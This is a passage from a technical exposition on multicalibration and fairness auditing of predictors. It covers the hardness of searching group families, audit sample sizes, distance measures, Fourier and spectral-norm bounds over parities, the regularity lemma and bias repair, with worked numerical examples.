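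An auditor who has to name the people harmed needs a group from the family, and f may show that the predictor is wrong without identifying one. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) makes a similar distinction for an error that measures how much decision makers could gain by adjusting the predictions. A learner that may return any function is enough for a limited check, but the paper's full test uses a learner that returns a function from the class.

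### From multicalibration back to learning

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a multicalibrated predictor can be used to build a weak agnostic learner, so no method of reaching multicalibration avoids this search.

To guess outcomes about as well as the functions in some family can, we train a predictor p that is multicalibrated on the corresponding groups and on the whole population, then guess that the outcome will occur when p(x) is above 1/2. If the multicalibration is exact, these guesses do at least as well as the best function in the family, by the argument already given for calibrated multiaccuracy.

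The 2017 theorem allows for a tolerance α and a minimum group size γ. If some function in the family has correlation ρ with the outcomes, the learner achieves the smaller of ρ − 2γ and ρ/4 − 4α. For ρ = 0.4, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that is 0.06. The first term covers groups too small for the multicalibration guarantee. A function that is +1 for less than a fraction γ of people is −1 for nearly everyone, so always guessing −1 does nearly as well.

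Multicalibration and weak agnostic learning therefore take the same amount of computation, up to factors polynomial in the tolerances and the minimum group size.

### The same equivalence for decisions

Kearns and colleagues independently proved a parallel result for yes-or-no decisions. They measure a violation by multiplying a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Their auditor is given each person's protected attributes, outcome and decision, but not the other data behind the decision, which a company may keep secret.

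The auditor tries to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. In one example of fairness gerrymandering, black women are a quarter of the population and all of them are rejected, while the overall acceptance rate is 50%. The violation is the group's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, or 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The rule "accepted unless a black woman" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly, because it is wrong only about white men.

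When half of all people are accepted, a group with violation γ gives a rule that correctly predicts the decisions for a fraction 1/2 + 2γ of people. The group's gap contributes γ, and the opposite gap among everyone else contributes another γ. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance gives a group with a violation, so the two tasks are equivalent. For false positives, the auditor does the same using only people without the outcome.

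The equivalence holds for each population separately. If logistic regression or boosting predicts the decisions well on a particular dataset, it can also audit that dataset, even if its worst-case performance is poor. A group found this way can be verified on new data by computing a single average. But if the method finds no such group, a violation may still exist.

### Which families are hard to search

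A conjunction is a group defined by particular values of some attributes. Kearns and colleagues use known results about learning to show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can audit the family of all conjunctions on every population. The same is true of groups defined by a weighted score above a cutoff. Their theorem concerns decision rates, but auditing for multicalibration is also hard for any family that is hard to learn even when the learner may return any function.

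Shallow decision trees are much easier to audit. A tree of depth four that sorts people into members and non-members has at most 16 leaves, each a conjunction of at most four attribute values. The tree's group is a union of leaves, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. If the group has a weighted error of 0.016, some leaf has an error of at least 0.001. An auditor can therefore check the 3.8 million short conjunctions instead of the far larger number of trees, although the error to detect may be 16 times smaller. This shortcut doesn't work for large trees, because a tree with 51 leaves can represent any conjunction of 50 attributes.

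Groups defined by small circuits are hard to find for a more basic reason. If one-way functions exist, there are families of small circuits whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose one of these circuits, unknown to the auditor, determines everyone's outcome, and the predictor predicts 0.5 for everyone. The people for whom the circuit outputs 1 form a group in the family, and the prediction is 0.5 too low for all of them. An efficient auditor that could find this group, or anything correlated with it, could also distinguish the outcomes from coin tosses, so no efficient auditor can find it.

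More generally, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for some families grows at least as a fixed power of the number of groups, which is exponential in d when there are 2^d groups. These are worst cases in which a cipher generates the outcomes, and that is rare in practice. But they imply that a guarantee for all groups in a rich family must rest on some assumption about the family or the population.

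### Finding one failure and measuring the total

Post-processing needs only one biased slice at a time, but a regulator may want the predictor's total error. Okoroafor shows that this can be much harder. Suppose the auditor has a subroutine that takes any set of weighted people and returns the group function with the largest weighted sum. (This is a strong form of learning, called empirical risk minimization.)

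Two calls per predicted value are enough for the swap error, one for each sign. The ordinary error requires the same group at all m predicted values. The auditor doesn't know in advance whether that group's predictions are too high or too low at each value, so there are 2^m combinations of signs to try. With ten values, the swap error takes 20 calls and the ordinary error takes 1,024. With 100 values, the numbers are 200 and about 10³⁰.

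Okoroafor proves that no method can avoid this in general. Even when the subroutine is fast, approximating the ordinary error closely is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve many problems widely believed to be intractable. For some families, it is easier to train a new multicalibrated predictor than to compute the error of an existing one.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence with learning. If the worst single slice has error s, the total is between s and m·s, so finding that slice determines the total only up to a factor of m. Okoroafor reduces the factor to √m with fewer than 4m calls, but for 100 values that is still a factor of 10.

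The comparison is reversed for data, where the swap error has the larger bound. Ignoring logarithms, estimating the swap error to within ε takes at most about m·d/ε² people, where d is the family's VC dimension. Estimating the ordinary error takes at most about (m + d)/ε². For m = 100 and d = 20, these bounds are 2,000/ε² and 120/ε².

### How many people an audit needs

An auditor who checks 1,000 slices at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms from a perfect predictor. The auditor can avoid most of these by requiring stronger evidence from each slice, and the number of people needed per slice grows slowly with the number of slices. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency in a slice of n people differs from the true one by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). To estimate every slice to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it is enough to have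 about 185 people in a single slice, 530 in each of 1,000 slices, or 875 in each of a million.

When a family of groups is infinite, its VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of groups. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people that the family can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. If it is unlimited, the auditor can fit a group to the noise. Kearns and colleagues criticise an earlier method for allowing this by searching all possible subgroups. The auditor can also guard against fitting noise by searching for a group in one half of the data and testing it on the other half, which requires only one comparison.

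A further problem arises when a company or regulator uses one sample to choose among many predictors. The chosen predictor may look well calibrated only by chance. *Uniform convergence* prevents this by ensuring that the estimates are accurate for every group and every candidate predictor at once. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, consider groups with at least a share γ of the population and slices with at least a share ψ of their group. For finite collections G of groups and H of predictors, and prediction intervals of width λ, they prove that all the estimates are within ε, except with probability δ, if the sample size is a constant times

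log(|G|·|H|/(δλ)) / (ε²γψ).

The smallest slice contains about a fraction γψ of the sample, so the formula puts log(|G|·|H|/(δλ))/ε² people in it, before the constant. With a million groups, a million predictors, δ = 0.05 and the other parameters at 0.1, the whole sample is about 330,000 people, again before the constant. Shabat and colleagues also prove that the factor 1/(ε²γψ) is unavoidable. For infinite classes of predictors, their upper bound has ψ² in place of ψ.

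All the candidates may be poorly calibrated even if the estimates are accurate. The guarantee also doesn't cover the class of all possible predictors, because that class contains one that fits the sample perfectly and may predict badly for people outside the sample.

The choice of intervals, or bins, also affects the result. If predictions of 0.45 are 0.1 too low and equally common predictions of 0.55 are 0.1 too high, the errors cancel in a bin from 0.4 to 0.6. Narrower bins would reveal these errors but add more noise. In a sample of 1,000 people with predictions near 0.5, even a perfect predictor has a summed error of about 0.04 on average with ten equal bins and 0.13 with a hundred.

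### A measure without bins

*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids bins by using a running total. The method sorts the members of a group by their predictions, adds up the residuals y − p(x) from lowest prediction to highest, and divides each running total by the size of the group. The *Kuiper statistic* D is the highest value of the result minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. This equals the largest absolute sum of residuals over any interval of predictions, divided by the size of the group.

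Predictor R, for example, is 0.1 too low for the half of group A with a prediction of 0.3, and 0.1 too high for the half with 0.7. The running total rises to 0.05 and returns to zero, so D = 0.05. The sum of absolute errors within the group is 0.1. D never exceeds that sum and is much smaller when residuals keep changing sign. If they alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 over ten equally common predictions, D is only 0.01. This cancellation suppresses noise but can also hide real errors.

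To compare groups of different sizes, Guy and colleagues divide D by σ = √(Σ p(x)·(1 − p(x)))/n, where the sum runs over the group's n members. This is the standard deviation of the group's average residual when the predictor is perfect. Their overall measure is

M = max over groups of D·σ₀/σ,

where σ₀ is the value for the whole population, which always counts as one of the groups. Since σ shrinks like 1/√n, a group's weight is roughly the square root of its share of the population. In the summed error, the weight is the share itself. Of the groups A, B and C in the earlier table, A has the largest summed error. Weighted by square roots, their errors are about 0.013, 0.020 and 0.013, so B is the worst, with 1% of the population and a residual of 0.2.

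Without weighting, small groups produce the largest values of D. Guy and colleagues predicted which of 134,094 Californian households had a tablet computer, and generated up to 1,000 groups by repeatedly splitting the data at random. Recalibrating the model on the whole population reduced M from 0.057 to 0.017. The largest unweighted D rose from 0.41 to 0.53, but it came from groups so small that even a perfect predictor would have had a D of about 0.2.

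M doesn't correct for the number of groups. In a smaller test on Orange County, recalibration brought the error for the whole population down to the level expected of a perfect predictor, yet M was still 4.5 times σ₀. This ratio isn't decisive, because with 1,000 large, independent groups, the largest ratio would typically be between 3.5 and 4 even if every prediction were right. Overlap between groups lowers that range, while groups of about ten households can raise it. Selecting groups at random doesn't solve the search problem either, since it can easily miss the group on which predictions fail.

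### Distance to the nearest multicalibrated predictor

Another measure of error is how much a predictor would have to change to pass. For ordinary calibration, the *distance to calibration* is the smallest average change |p(x) − q(x)| that turns p into a perfectly calibrated predictor q. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, even when all the true probabilities are known. Every division of the population into parts gives a calibrated predictor, which assigns each part its average true probability, and there are a great many divisions to compare.

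Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, extend this distance to groups in several ways:

- The *worst-group distance* is the distance to calibration within each group, multiplied by the group's share of the population, for the group where the result is largest.
- The *distance to multicalibration* is the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on every group at once.
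- The *intersection distance* is the same, but also requires calibration on every intersection of groups.

The four-cell example shows how they differ from the summed error and M. The predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone, and the family contains the whole population, the group x1 = +1 and the group x2 = +1. If the true probability rises from 0.2 to 0.24 where only x2 is +1, and falls from 0.8 to 0.76 where both attributes are −1, the average in the group x2 = +1 becomes 0.52 and the averages in the other two groups stay at 0.5.

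| Measure | Original truth | Changed truth |
|---|---|---|
| Summed error | 0 | 0.01 |
| M, in a large sample | 0 | 0.014 |
| Worst-group distance | 0 | 0.01 |
| Distance to multicalibration | 0 | 0.28 |
| Intersection distance | 0.3 | 0.28 |

The distance to multicalibration jumps because the two groups now require different constant predictions. In the group x1 = +1, a calibrated predictor must assign either 0.5 to both cells or the true probabilities. In the group x2 = +1, it must assign either 0.52 to both cells or the true probabilities. The groups share a cell, which can't receive both 0.5 and 0.52, so the only multicalibrated predictor left is the one that assigns every cell its true probability, at an average distance of 0.28.

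Any change of this kind, however small, causes a similar jump. No finite sample can rule out a small enough change, so no audit can reliably estimate the distance to multicalibration. Derhake and colleagues prove this using a similar example with three types of people, and find the same problem for low-degree multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy.

The worst-group distance varies smoothly with the truth, but a small distance doesn't mean that a small change to the predictor can fix it. Derhake and colleagues construct predictors whose worst-group distance is tiny, yet no small change lowers it, and even halving it requires a large change. Nearby predictors can only compromise between the groups, as they would between 0.5 and 0.52.

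The intersection distance also varies smoothly, and it equals the distance to multicalibration except when the true probabilities coincide in special ways, as in the original four-cell example. In that example, it is 0.3 for a predictor that is exactly multicalibrated, so it tests a stronger requirement than multicalibration. That may be an advantage, because this predictor's predictions are wrong for everyone.

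An auditor can estimate the intersection distance by grouping people who have identical memberships into cells, measuring the distance to calibration in each cell, and averaging the results weighted by the cells' shares. This is feasible for a few groups, but the guarantee is loose. With four cells, an estimate of 0.01 is compatible with a true distance of up to about 0.8.

With k groups there can be about 2^k cells, so the number of people required can grow exponentially with k. Derhake and colleagues compare two populations in which the predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone. In the first, everyone's true probability is 0.5. In the second, everyone in a random half of the cells has the outcome and no one in the other half does, so the distance is 0.5. An auditor must see two people from the same cell to tell the populations apart, which takes a sample on the order of a million people when there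 are 40 groups.

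## Writing group indicators as sums of parities

Checking overlapping groups one at a time repeats a lot of work, because their errors are related. When people have yes-or-no attributes, the indicator of any group is a weighted sum of functions called parities. The predictor's error on the group is the sum of its errors on the parities, with the same weights.

### Parities and Fourier coefficients

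An input x has d attributes, each coded as +1 or −1. For any set S of attributes, the *parity* χ_S(x) is the product of the attributes in S. It equals +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. The parity of the empty set is the constant 1. There are 2^d parities, one for each set S. For two attributes, they are 1, x1, x2 and x1·x2.

We assume for now that all 2^d combinations of attributes are equally common (the *uniform distribution*). Every parity except the constant then averages to zero, because we can pick one attribute in S and pair each combination with the one that differs only in that attribute. The parity has opposite signs on each pair, so the two values cancel.

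The product of two parities is also a parity. For example, (x1·x2)·(x2·x3) = x1·x3, because x2² = 1. The product of a parity with itself is 1 for everyone. The product of two different parities contains at least one attribute, so it averages to zero, which means the two parities are *orthogonal*.

There are as many parities as combinations of attributes, and orthogonality means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. We can therefore write every function f of the attributes as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

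f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S)·χ_S(x).

The weight f̂(S) is the *Fourier coefficient* of f on S. Multiplying both sides by χ_S(x) and averaging eliminates every term on the right except the one for S, so f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)].

Take the group with x1 = x2 = +1. Its indicator is the product of (1 + x1)/2 and (1 + x2)/2, since each factor is 1 when its attribute is +1 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out gives

g(x) = (1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2)/4,

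so all four coefficients are 1/4. For members, the four terms in the bracket add up to 4. For everyone else, two terms are +1 and two are −1, so they cancel.

Orthogonality also simplifies the average product of two functions. If we expand both and multiply, only the terms with matching sets survive the averaging:

E[f(x)·h(x)] = Σ_S f̂(S)·ĥ(S).

This is *Plancherel's identity*. Setting h = f gives *Parseval's identity*, E[f(x)²] = Σ_S f̂(S)². Bun (2022), in *BLR Test, Influence*, uses them to get a function's average and variance from its coefficients. The average is the coefficient on the empty set, and the variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients. A group indicator g satisfies g² = g, so the squares of its coefficients add up to the group's share of the population, which is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 in the example.

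### The error on a group

For a predicted value v, let r_v(x) be the residual p\*(x) − v for people who receive v, and 0 for everyone else. The *bias* of group g at v is E[g(x)·r_v(x)]. This is the weighted residual in the multicalibration formula, because y averages to p\*(x) among people with attributes x. Plancherel's identity turns it into

bias of g at v = Σ_S ĝ(S)·r̂_v(S).

This and the bounds that follow from it are short derivations from a textbook identity. An error can be detected on a group only if some parity appears in the expansions of both the group's indicator and the error.

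In the four-cell example, everyone receives 0.5 and the residual is 0.3·x1·x2. Its only nonzero coefficient is 0.3, on the set of both attributes, so the bias of any group is 0.3 times the group's own coefficient on x1·x2:

| Group | Indicator | Coefficient on x1·x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = +1 | (1 + x1)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = +1 | (1 + x2)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both +1 | (1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2)/4 | 1/4 | +0.075 |
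| At least one +1 | (3 + x1 + x2 − x1·x2)/4 | −1/4 | −0.075 |
| x1 and x2 equal | (1 + x1·x2)/2 | 1/2 | +0.15 |

More generally, the indicator of a group that depends on k attributes is a weighted sum of parities of at most k attributes. So if r_v contains only parities of more than k attributes, every group that depends on at most k attributes passes at v.

The majority example of Casacuberta and colleagues, in which a multiaccurate predictor carries no information about the outcome, works similarly. The outcome occurs when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are +1, so p\* = 1/2 + (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3)/4. The predictor uses the same formula with the sign of x3 reversed, which leaves a residual of (x3 − x1·x2·x3)/2. Both terms contain x3, so the residual averages to zero on every group that depends only on x1 and x2. For any p\*, reversing the sign of one attribute leaves a residual whose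 terms all contain that attribute, so it averages to zero on every group that doesn't depend on that attribute.

Multicalibration can catch errors that multiaccuracy misses because restricting the residual to a level set changes its coefficients. Predictor R, from the comparison of weaker requirements, assigns 0.3 or 0.7 and is calibrated overall but wrong by 0.1 within group A. Let x1 be +1 for members of A, and let x2 be +1 for people who receive 0.7. The full residual is −0.1·x1·x2. The indicator of A is (1 + x1)/2, which has no x1·x2 term, so R is multiaccurate on A. To restrict the residual to people who receive 0.3, multiply it by (1 − x2)/2:

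r_0.3(x) = 0.05·x1 − 0.05·x1·x2.

Half of the error has moved to x1, where it appears as bias in A. The bias of A is 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is a quarter of the population times a residual of 0.1. A constant predictor has only one level set, so none of the error moves to x1, and neither single-attribute group shows the error in the four-cell example.

### A bound from the spectral norm

A parity has a bias too. At v it is E[χ_S(x)·r_v(x)], which is the coefficient r̂_v(S). Taking absolute values in the bias identity gives

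|bias of g at v| ≤ Σ_S |ĝ(S)|·|r̂_v(S)| ≤ (Σ_S |ĝ(S)|) · max_S |r̂_v(S)|.

The first factor on the right is the *spectral norm* of g, and the second is the largest parity bias. If no parity has a large bias, no group with a small spectral norm does either. This applies the rule for weighted sums of groups from *Omnipredictors* to parities. Adding up over the predicted values shows that a group's summed error is at most its spectral norm times the multicalibration error measured on all parities.

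Every nonempty group has a spectral norm of at least 1. For any member x, the terms ĝ(S)·χ_S(x) add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1.

Conjunctions of any length reach this minimum. The indicator of a conjunction of k attributes is a product of k factors of the form (1 + x_i)/2 or (1 − x_i)/2. Multiplying out gives 2^k terms with coefficients of ±1/2^k, so the spectral norm is exactly 1. If every parity has a bias of at most 0.01, so does every conjunction. This bound adds no information for a conjunction of seven or more attributes, because under the uniform distribution the group contains less than 1% of people, and its weighted error can't exceed its share of the population.

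*Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals* (Feldman and Kothari, 2013) uses the same product to expand groups of the form "at least one of these k attributes". The indicator of such a group is 1 minus a conjunction, so its spectral norm is below 2. The group in the table with at least one attribute equal to +1 has spectral norm 6/4 = 1.5.

If a decision tree picks out a group, the group's indicator is the sum of the indicators of the tree's "yes" leaves. Each leaf is a conjunction, so the spectral norm of the group's indicator is at most the number of leaves. Ada, Fawzi and Hatami (2012), in *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions*, credit Kushilevitz and Mansour with a more general bound that covers *parity decision trees*, which can test the parity of several attributes at each step instead of the value of one.

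These bounds reduce the number of checks needed to audit shallow trees. A tree of depth four is a weighted sum of parities of at most four attributes each. With 50 attributes, there are 251,176 such parities, compared with 3.8 million conjunctions of at most four attribute values. As with conjunctions, the audit may have to detect an error 16 times smaller than the tree's.

The bound is much weaker for groups defined by a count, such as "at least half of these n risk factors". Ada and colleagues show that the spectral norm for such groups grows like a power of n when the cutoff is fixed at 2 or more, and exponentially when the cutoff is half of n. Direct calculation gives a spectral norm of 1.5 for "at least 2 of 3", about 193 for "at least 11 of 21", and about 3.8 million for "at least 26 of 51". To guarantee a bias below 0.01 for the last group, the bound would require every parity bias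 to be below 3 in a billion. A spectral norm this large makes the guarantee useless, but it doesn't prove that the group's bias can be large when every parity bias is small.

A theorem of Green and Sanders, which Ada and colleagues cite, describes the groups for which the bound works well. If a yes-or-no function has a spectral norm below some constant, we can build it by adding and subtracting a bounded number of indicators, each equal to 1 exactly when certain parities take specified values. Such an indicator is a conjunction when each of its parities is a single attribute.

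### From conjunctions back to parities

Parities can also be written as signed sums of conjunctions, but the resulting bound on bias is much weaker than in the other direction. The parity x1·x2 is +1 in two cells and −1 in the other two, so it is a signed sum of four conjunctions. A parity of k attributes is a signed sum of 2^k conjunctions, one for each combination of values, so its bias is at most 2^k times the largest bias of any conjunction.

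In the worst case, this factor is unavoidable. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 + 0.3·x1·x2·…·x10 and the predictor assigns everyone 0.5. The parity of the ten attributes has a bias of 0.3. Every conjunction that leaves out at least one of the ten has a bias of zero. A conjunction of all ten has a residual of ±0.3 but covers only 1/1,024 of the population, so its bias is about 0.0003.

A sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the biases of all 1,024 parities of the ten attributes to within 0.073 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. A bias of 0.3 is therefore easy to detect. But each of the 1,024 full conjunctions has about one person in the sample on average, which is too few to estimate its bias, and shorter conjunctions don't reveal the bias.

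Decision trees have the same problem. *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) points out that a parity of n bits has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but an ordinary decision tree must query all n bits on every path to compute it. A parity decision tree needs only one query.

Parities are useful for testing a predictor, but few describe groups that anyone would want to protect. For example, people with an even number of ten unrelated traits have nothing obvious in common. An auditor who finds a large parity bias still has to identify a recognisable group that it affects. If the parity involves many attributes, every such group may have a tiny weighted error.

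Each parity χ_S equals +1 on one group of people and −1 on everyone else, so the group's indicator is (1 + χ_S)/2. If the predictor is calibrated overall, the parity bias is twice the bias of this group. Multicalibration on the parity groups and the whole population therefore limits every parity bias.

### Populations that are not uniform

In real populations, some attributes are rare and many are correlated. The expansion of a group indicator still holds, because it is an equation about each individual. Averaging over the actual population gives

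E[g(x)·r_v(x)] = Σ_S ĝ(S)·E[χ_S(x)·r_v(x)].

The coefficients ĝ(S) are still averages under the uniform distribution and depend only on how the group is defined. The parity biases are averages over the actual population. The spectral-norm bound therefore holds for every distribution. When the population is not uniform, orthogonality and Parseval's identity generally fail, and a parity bias is no longer the residual's coefficient on that parity.

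Suppose that in the four-cell example, 40% of people have both attributes at +1, 40% have both at −1, and 10% have each mixed combination, so the attributes have a correlation of 0.6. If everyone still receives a prediction of 0.5, the residual is still 0.3·x1·x2, and the parity x1·x2 has the same bias of 0.3. But the constant parity has a bias of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, because the average true probability has risen to 0.68. The bias of the intersection is (0.18 + 0 + 0 + 0.3)/4 = 0.12, which is its share of 0.4 times its residual of 0.3. The squares of the parity biases add up to 0.1224, while the mean squared residual is only 0.09, so Parseval's identity fails.

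Correlation between the attributes makes the error visible in the overall average, but recalibrating so that everyone receives 0.68 hides it again. The residual is then +0.12 where the attributes are equal and −0.48 where they differ, and it averages to zero over the whole population and over every group defined by a single attribute.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, construct a basis that adapts to the distribution. For a set S of k attributes, they replace the parity with

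ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^k·m_S(x)),

where m_S(x) is the share of the population with the same values as x on the attributes in S. Under the uniform distribution, m_S is 1/2^k and ψ_S is the ordinary parity. In the correlated example, the function for both attributes is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 where they are equal and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 where they differ. The residual that recalibration left behind is exactly 0.192 times this function.

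Ferrere and colleagues prove that if every combination of attributes occurs, ψ_S is orthogonal to every function that uses only some of the attributes in S, and its multiples are the only functions of the attributes in S with this property. So if a residual on a level set depends only on the attributes in S, and no group defined by just some of them reveals it, the residual must be a multiple of ψ_S.

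Every function still has a unique expansion in the new basis, but calculations are harder than with ordinary parities. The functions ψ_S are all orthogonal when attributes are independent, even if some attributes are rarer than others. If attributes are correlated, functions for sets that don't contain one another may not be orthogonal. In the correlated example, the average product of the two single-attribute functions is 0.6, the same as the correlation. Finding the coefficients then takes a regression instead of a separate average for each. The functions can also become very large on rare combinations of attributes. With ten attributes and a combination that one person in 100,000 has, ψ_S reaches about 98, so a few people can dominate an estimate.

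The theory also requires every combination of values to occur, which is rarely true of real data. If a form records religion as six yes-or-no columns with exactly one "yes", only 6 of the 64 combinations are possible. Many expansions then describe the same function equally well, and Ferrere and colleagues say there is no standard rule for choosing the best one. They use a regression that favours small and sparse coefficients, and describe it as a heuristic.

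They tried this on models trained on six datasets, using only single attributes or pairs. For the tree-based models, the short expansions accounted for 66% to 100% of the variance in the model's outputs. This is evidence that the models are simple, but their errors may not be. A model that captures only patterns in one or two attributes leaves any more complicated pattern in the residual, and groups based on one or two attributes may not detect it.

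### The regularity lemma

Multicalibration is also connected to complexity theory, through the question of what simple tests can distinguish. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2024) that multiaccuracy is the same as a notion Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan studied in 2009. The *regularity lemma* in that 2009 work shows that for any family of tests and any function, such as p\*, however complicated, some simple function p is multiaccurate to within ε on that family. No test in the family can then distinguish outcomes drawn from p\* from outcomes drawn from p by more than about ε. The lemma's name comes from a theorem of Szemerédi, which approximates any large graph by a limited number of random-looking pieces.

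Multicalibration strengthens the lemma. It divides the population into a number of parts proportional to 1/ε, which correspond to the level sets of a predictor. In each part that is not too small, with average true probability v,

|E[f(x)·(p\*(x) − v) | x is in the part]| ≤ ε for every test f.

No test in the family can distinguish the outcomes in a part from tosses of a single coin that comes up 1 with probability v, even if the true probabilities vary widely within the part. This guarantee doesn't cover parts that contain less than a share γ of the population. Since the number of parts is limited, choosing γ much smaller than ε keeps their combined share small.

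This has concrete consequences for a lender. Take a part with v = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, and let the tests be group indicators. Within the part,

E[f(x)·(y − v)] = v·(1 − v)·(E[f(x) | y = 1] − E[f(x) | y = 0]),

so a group's share among people who repaid differs from its share among people who defaulted by at most 0.01/0.16, or about 6 percentage points. The groups are also nearly useless for guessing who will repay. Always guessing "default" is right 80% of the time, and guessing from membership in any one group is right at most 82% of the time.

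Looking like a coin toss is a stronger property than being hard to guess. In a simplified version of an example from Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, half of a population has a true probability of 0.75 and the other half has 1. The best guess for everyone is that the outcome will occur, so knowing a person's half doesn't improve the guess. But the average probability is 7/8, so the second half has a residual of 1/8. Since that half is 1/2 of the population, the bias is 1/16, and a test for membership in it distinguishes the outcomes from tosses of a single coin with probability 7/8.

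An older way to build such a partition splits the population again each time a test finds a difference, which can produce exponentially many parts. The algorithms for multicalibration also merge parts with nearly the same average outcome. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan state that a circuit can sort people into the parts using functions from the family on the order of 1/ε² times. Casacuberta and colleagues later found that this count appears to be wrong for multicalibration. It holds for multiaccuracy, but the known construction for multicalibration uses the functions on the order of 1/ε⁶ times. For ε = 0.1, that is a million uses instead of a hundred, ignoring constants. The count is still polynomial in 1/ε, so the theorem keeps most of its strength, but the partition is much more complex than the original statement suggested.

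The theorem shows that a suitable partition exists, but finding it from data requires searching for tests that fail. For parities, this means finding the large Fourier coefficients among 2^d candidates.

If the tests are all the parities and the population is uniform, the restricted residual of each sufficiently large part has no Fourier coefficient above ε times the part's share of the population. The spectral-norm bound then implies that the average of g(x)·(p\*(x) − v) within the part is at most ε when g is the indicator of a conjunction, and at most sε when g is the indicator of a group picked out by a decision tree with s leaves.

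Small coefficients don't imply accurate predictions, because many of them can add up. Suppose again that a coin toss sets each true probability to 0 or 1, this time for each of the 1,048,576 equally common combinations of 20 attributes. If everyone receives a prediction of 0.5, the mean squared residual is 0.25. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the 1,048,576 coefficients add up to 0.25, so a typical coefficient is about 0.0005. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 98% chance that none exceeds 0.003, and in that case the predictor passes every parity test at that tolerance. The people whose true probability is 1 form a group with a bias of about 0.25, so by the spectral-norm bound its spectral norm must be at least 83. The actual value is about 400, far more than any short conjunction or small tree can have.

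## Searching for failures among Fourier coefficients

With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about a million parities, and a predictor can be biased on any of them at any predicted value. Only a few of these biases can be large at once, and correcting each one takes a single update, so the hard part is finding them.

### Few biases can be large

As before, r_v is the residual for people who receive prediction v and 0 for everyone else. Its Fourier coefficient r̂_v(S) is the bias of the parity χ_S at v. If all combinations of attributes are equally common, Parseval's identity says that the squares of the coefficients of r_v add up to E[r_v(x)²]. Each person belongs to exactly one level set, so adding over v gives

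Σ_v Σ_S r̂_v(S)² = E[(p\*(x) − p(x))²] ≤ 1.

If N pairs of a parity and a level set have coefficients of size at least γ, the left side is at least Nγ², so N is at most 1/γ². For γ = 0.1, there are at most 100 such pairs, however many attributes there are. *Sample-Preserving Search-to-Decision Reduction for Noisy Linear Equations over Large Moduli* (2026) uses the same argument to count the large coefficients of a single function with values ±1.

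The count depends on the uniform distribution. If everyone has the same attributes and a residual of 0.3, every parity has a bias of 0.3 or −0.3.

### Repairing a large bias

Suppose the parity χ_S has bias b on a level set that makes up a share μ of the population. Adding c·χ_S(x) to every prediction in that level set changes the mean squared error by

−2cb + c²μ,

because χ_S(x)² = 1 for everyone. The choice c = b lowers the error by b²(2 − μ), and the best choice, c = b/μ, lowers it by b²/μ. Both are at least b², so repairing a bias of size γ or more lowers the error by at least γ². This holds for any population, since it doesn't use orthogonality. A predictor that starts at 1/2 for everyone has a mean squared error of at most 1/4, so it needs at most 1/(4γ²) repairs, or 25 for γ = 0.1.

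A repair can push predictions outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping them to this range never raises the squared error, but it can bring back part of the bias. Suppose the prediction is 0.9 for everyone, and the true probability is 1 where x1 = +1 and 0.2 where x1 = −1. The bias on x1, averaged over the whole population, is 0.4, and the repair changes the predictions to 1.3 and 0.5. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.09 and the bias to zero. Clipping 1.3 to 1 lowers the error to 0.045 but raises the bias to 0.15.

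Each repair also splits a level set in two, which can hide the remaining errors, so it is not always best to repair the largest bias first. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 + 0.25·x1 + 0.1·x2·x3, everyone receives the prediction 0.5, and the auditor looks for biases of at least 0.08. Repairing x1, which has the largest bias, produces predictions of 0.75 and 0.25. The bias of 0.1 on x2·x3 is then split into 0.05 on each of the two level sets, so the search stops while every prediction is still wrong by 0.1. Repairing x2·x3 first leaves a bias of 0.125 on x1 in each level set, and the search goes on to correct every prediction.

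The auditor can avoid this problem by summing each parity's absolute biases over all level sets, as the multicalibration error does, and correcting the parity on all the level sets at once. As with groups, if the sum is ε, the best steps together lower the squared error by at least ε².

### Checking parities one at a time

The simplest search uses a sample to estimate the Fourier coefficient of every parity of at most, say, three attributes. With 20 attributes, there are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 such parities.

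For a given parity and predicted value v, each sampled person contributes χ_S(x)·(y − v) if their prediction is v, and 0 otherwise. Contributions lie between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average over n people misses the true bias by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−nt²/2). The chance that any of the 1,351 estimates misses is at most 1,351 times as large. Setting t = 0.02 and the total chance to 0.05 gives

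n = (2/0.02²)·ln(2 × 1,351/0.05) ≈ 5,000 × 10.9 ≈ 54,500.

With ten predicted values there are ten times as many estimates, but the sample only has to grow to about 66,000.

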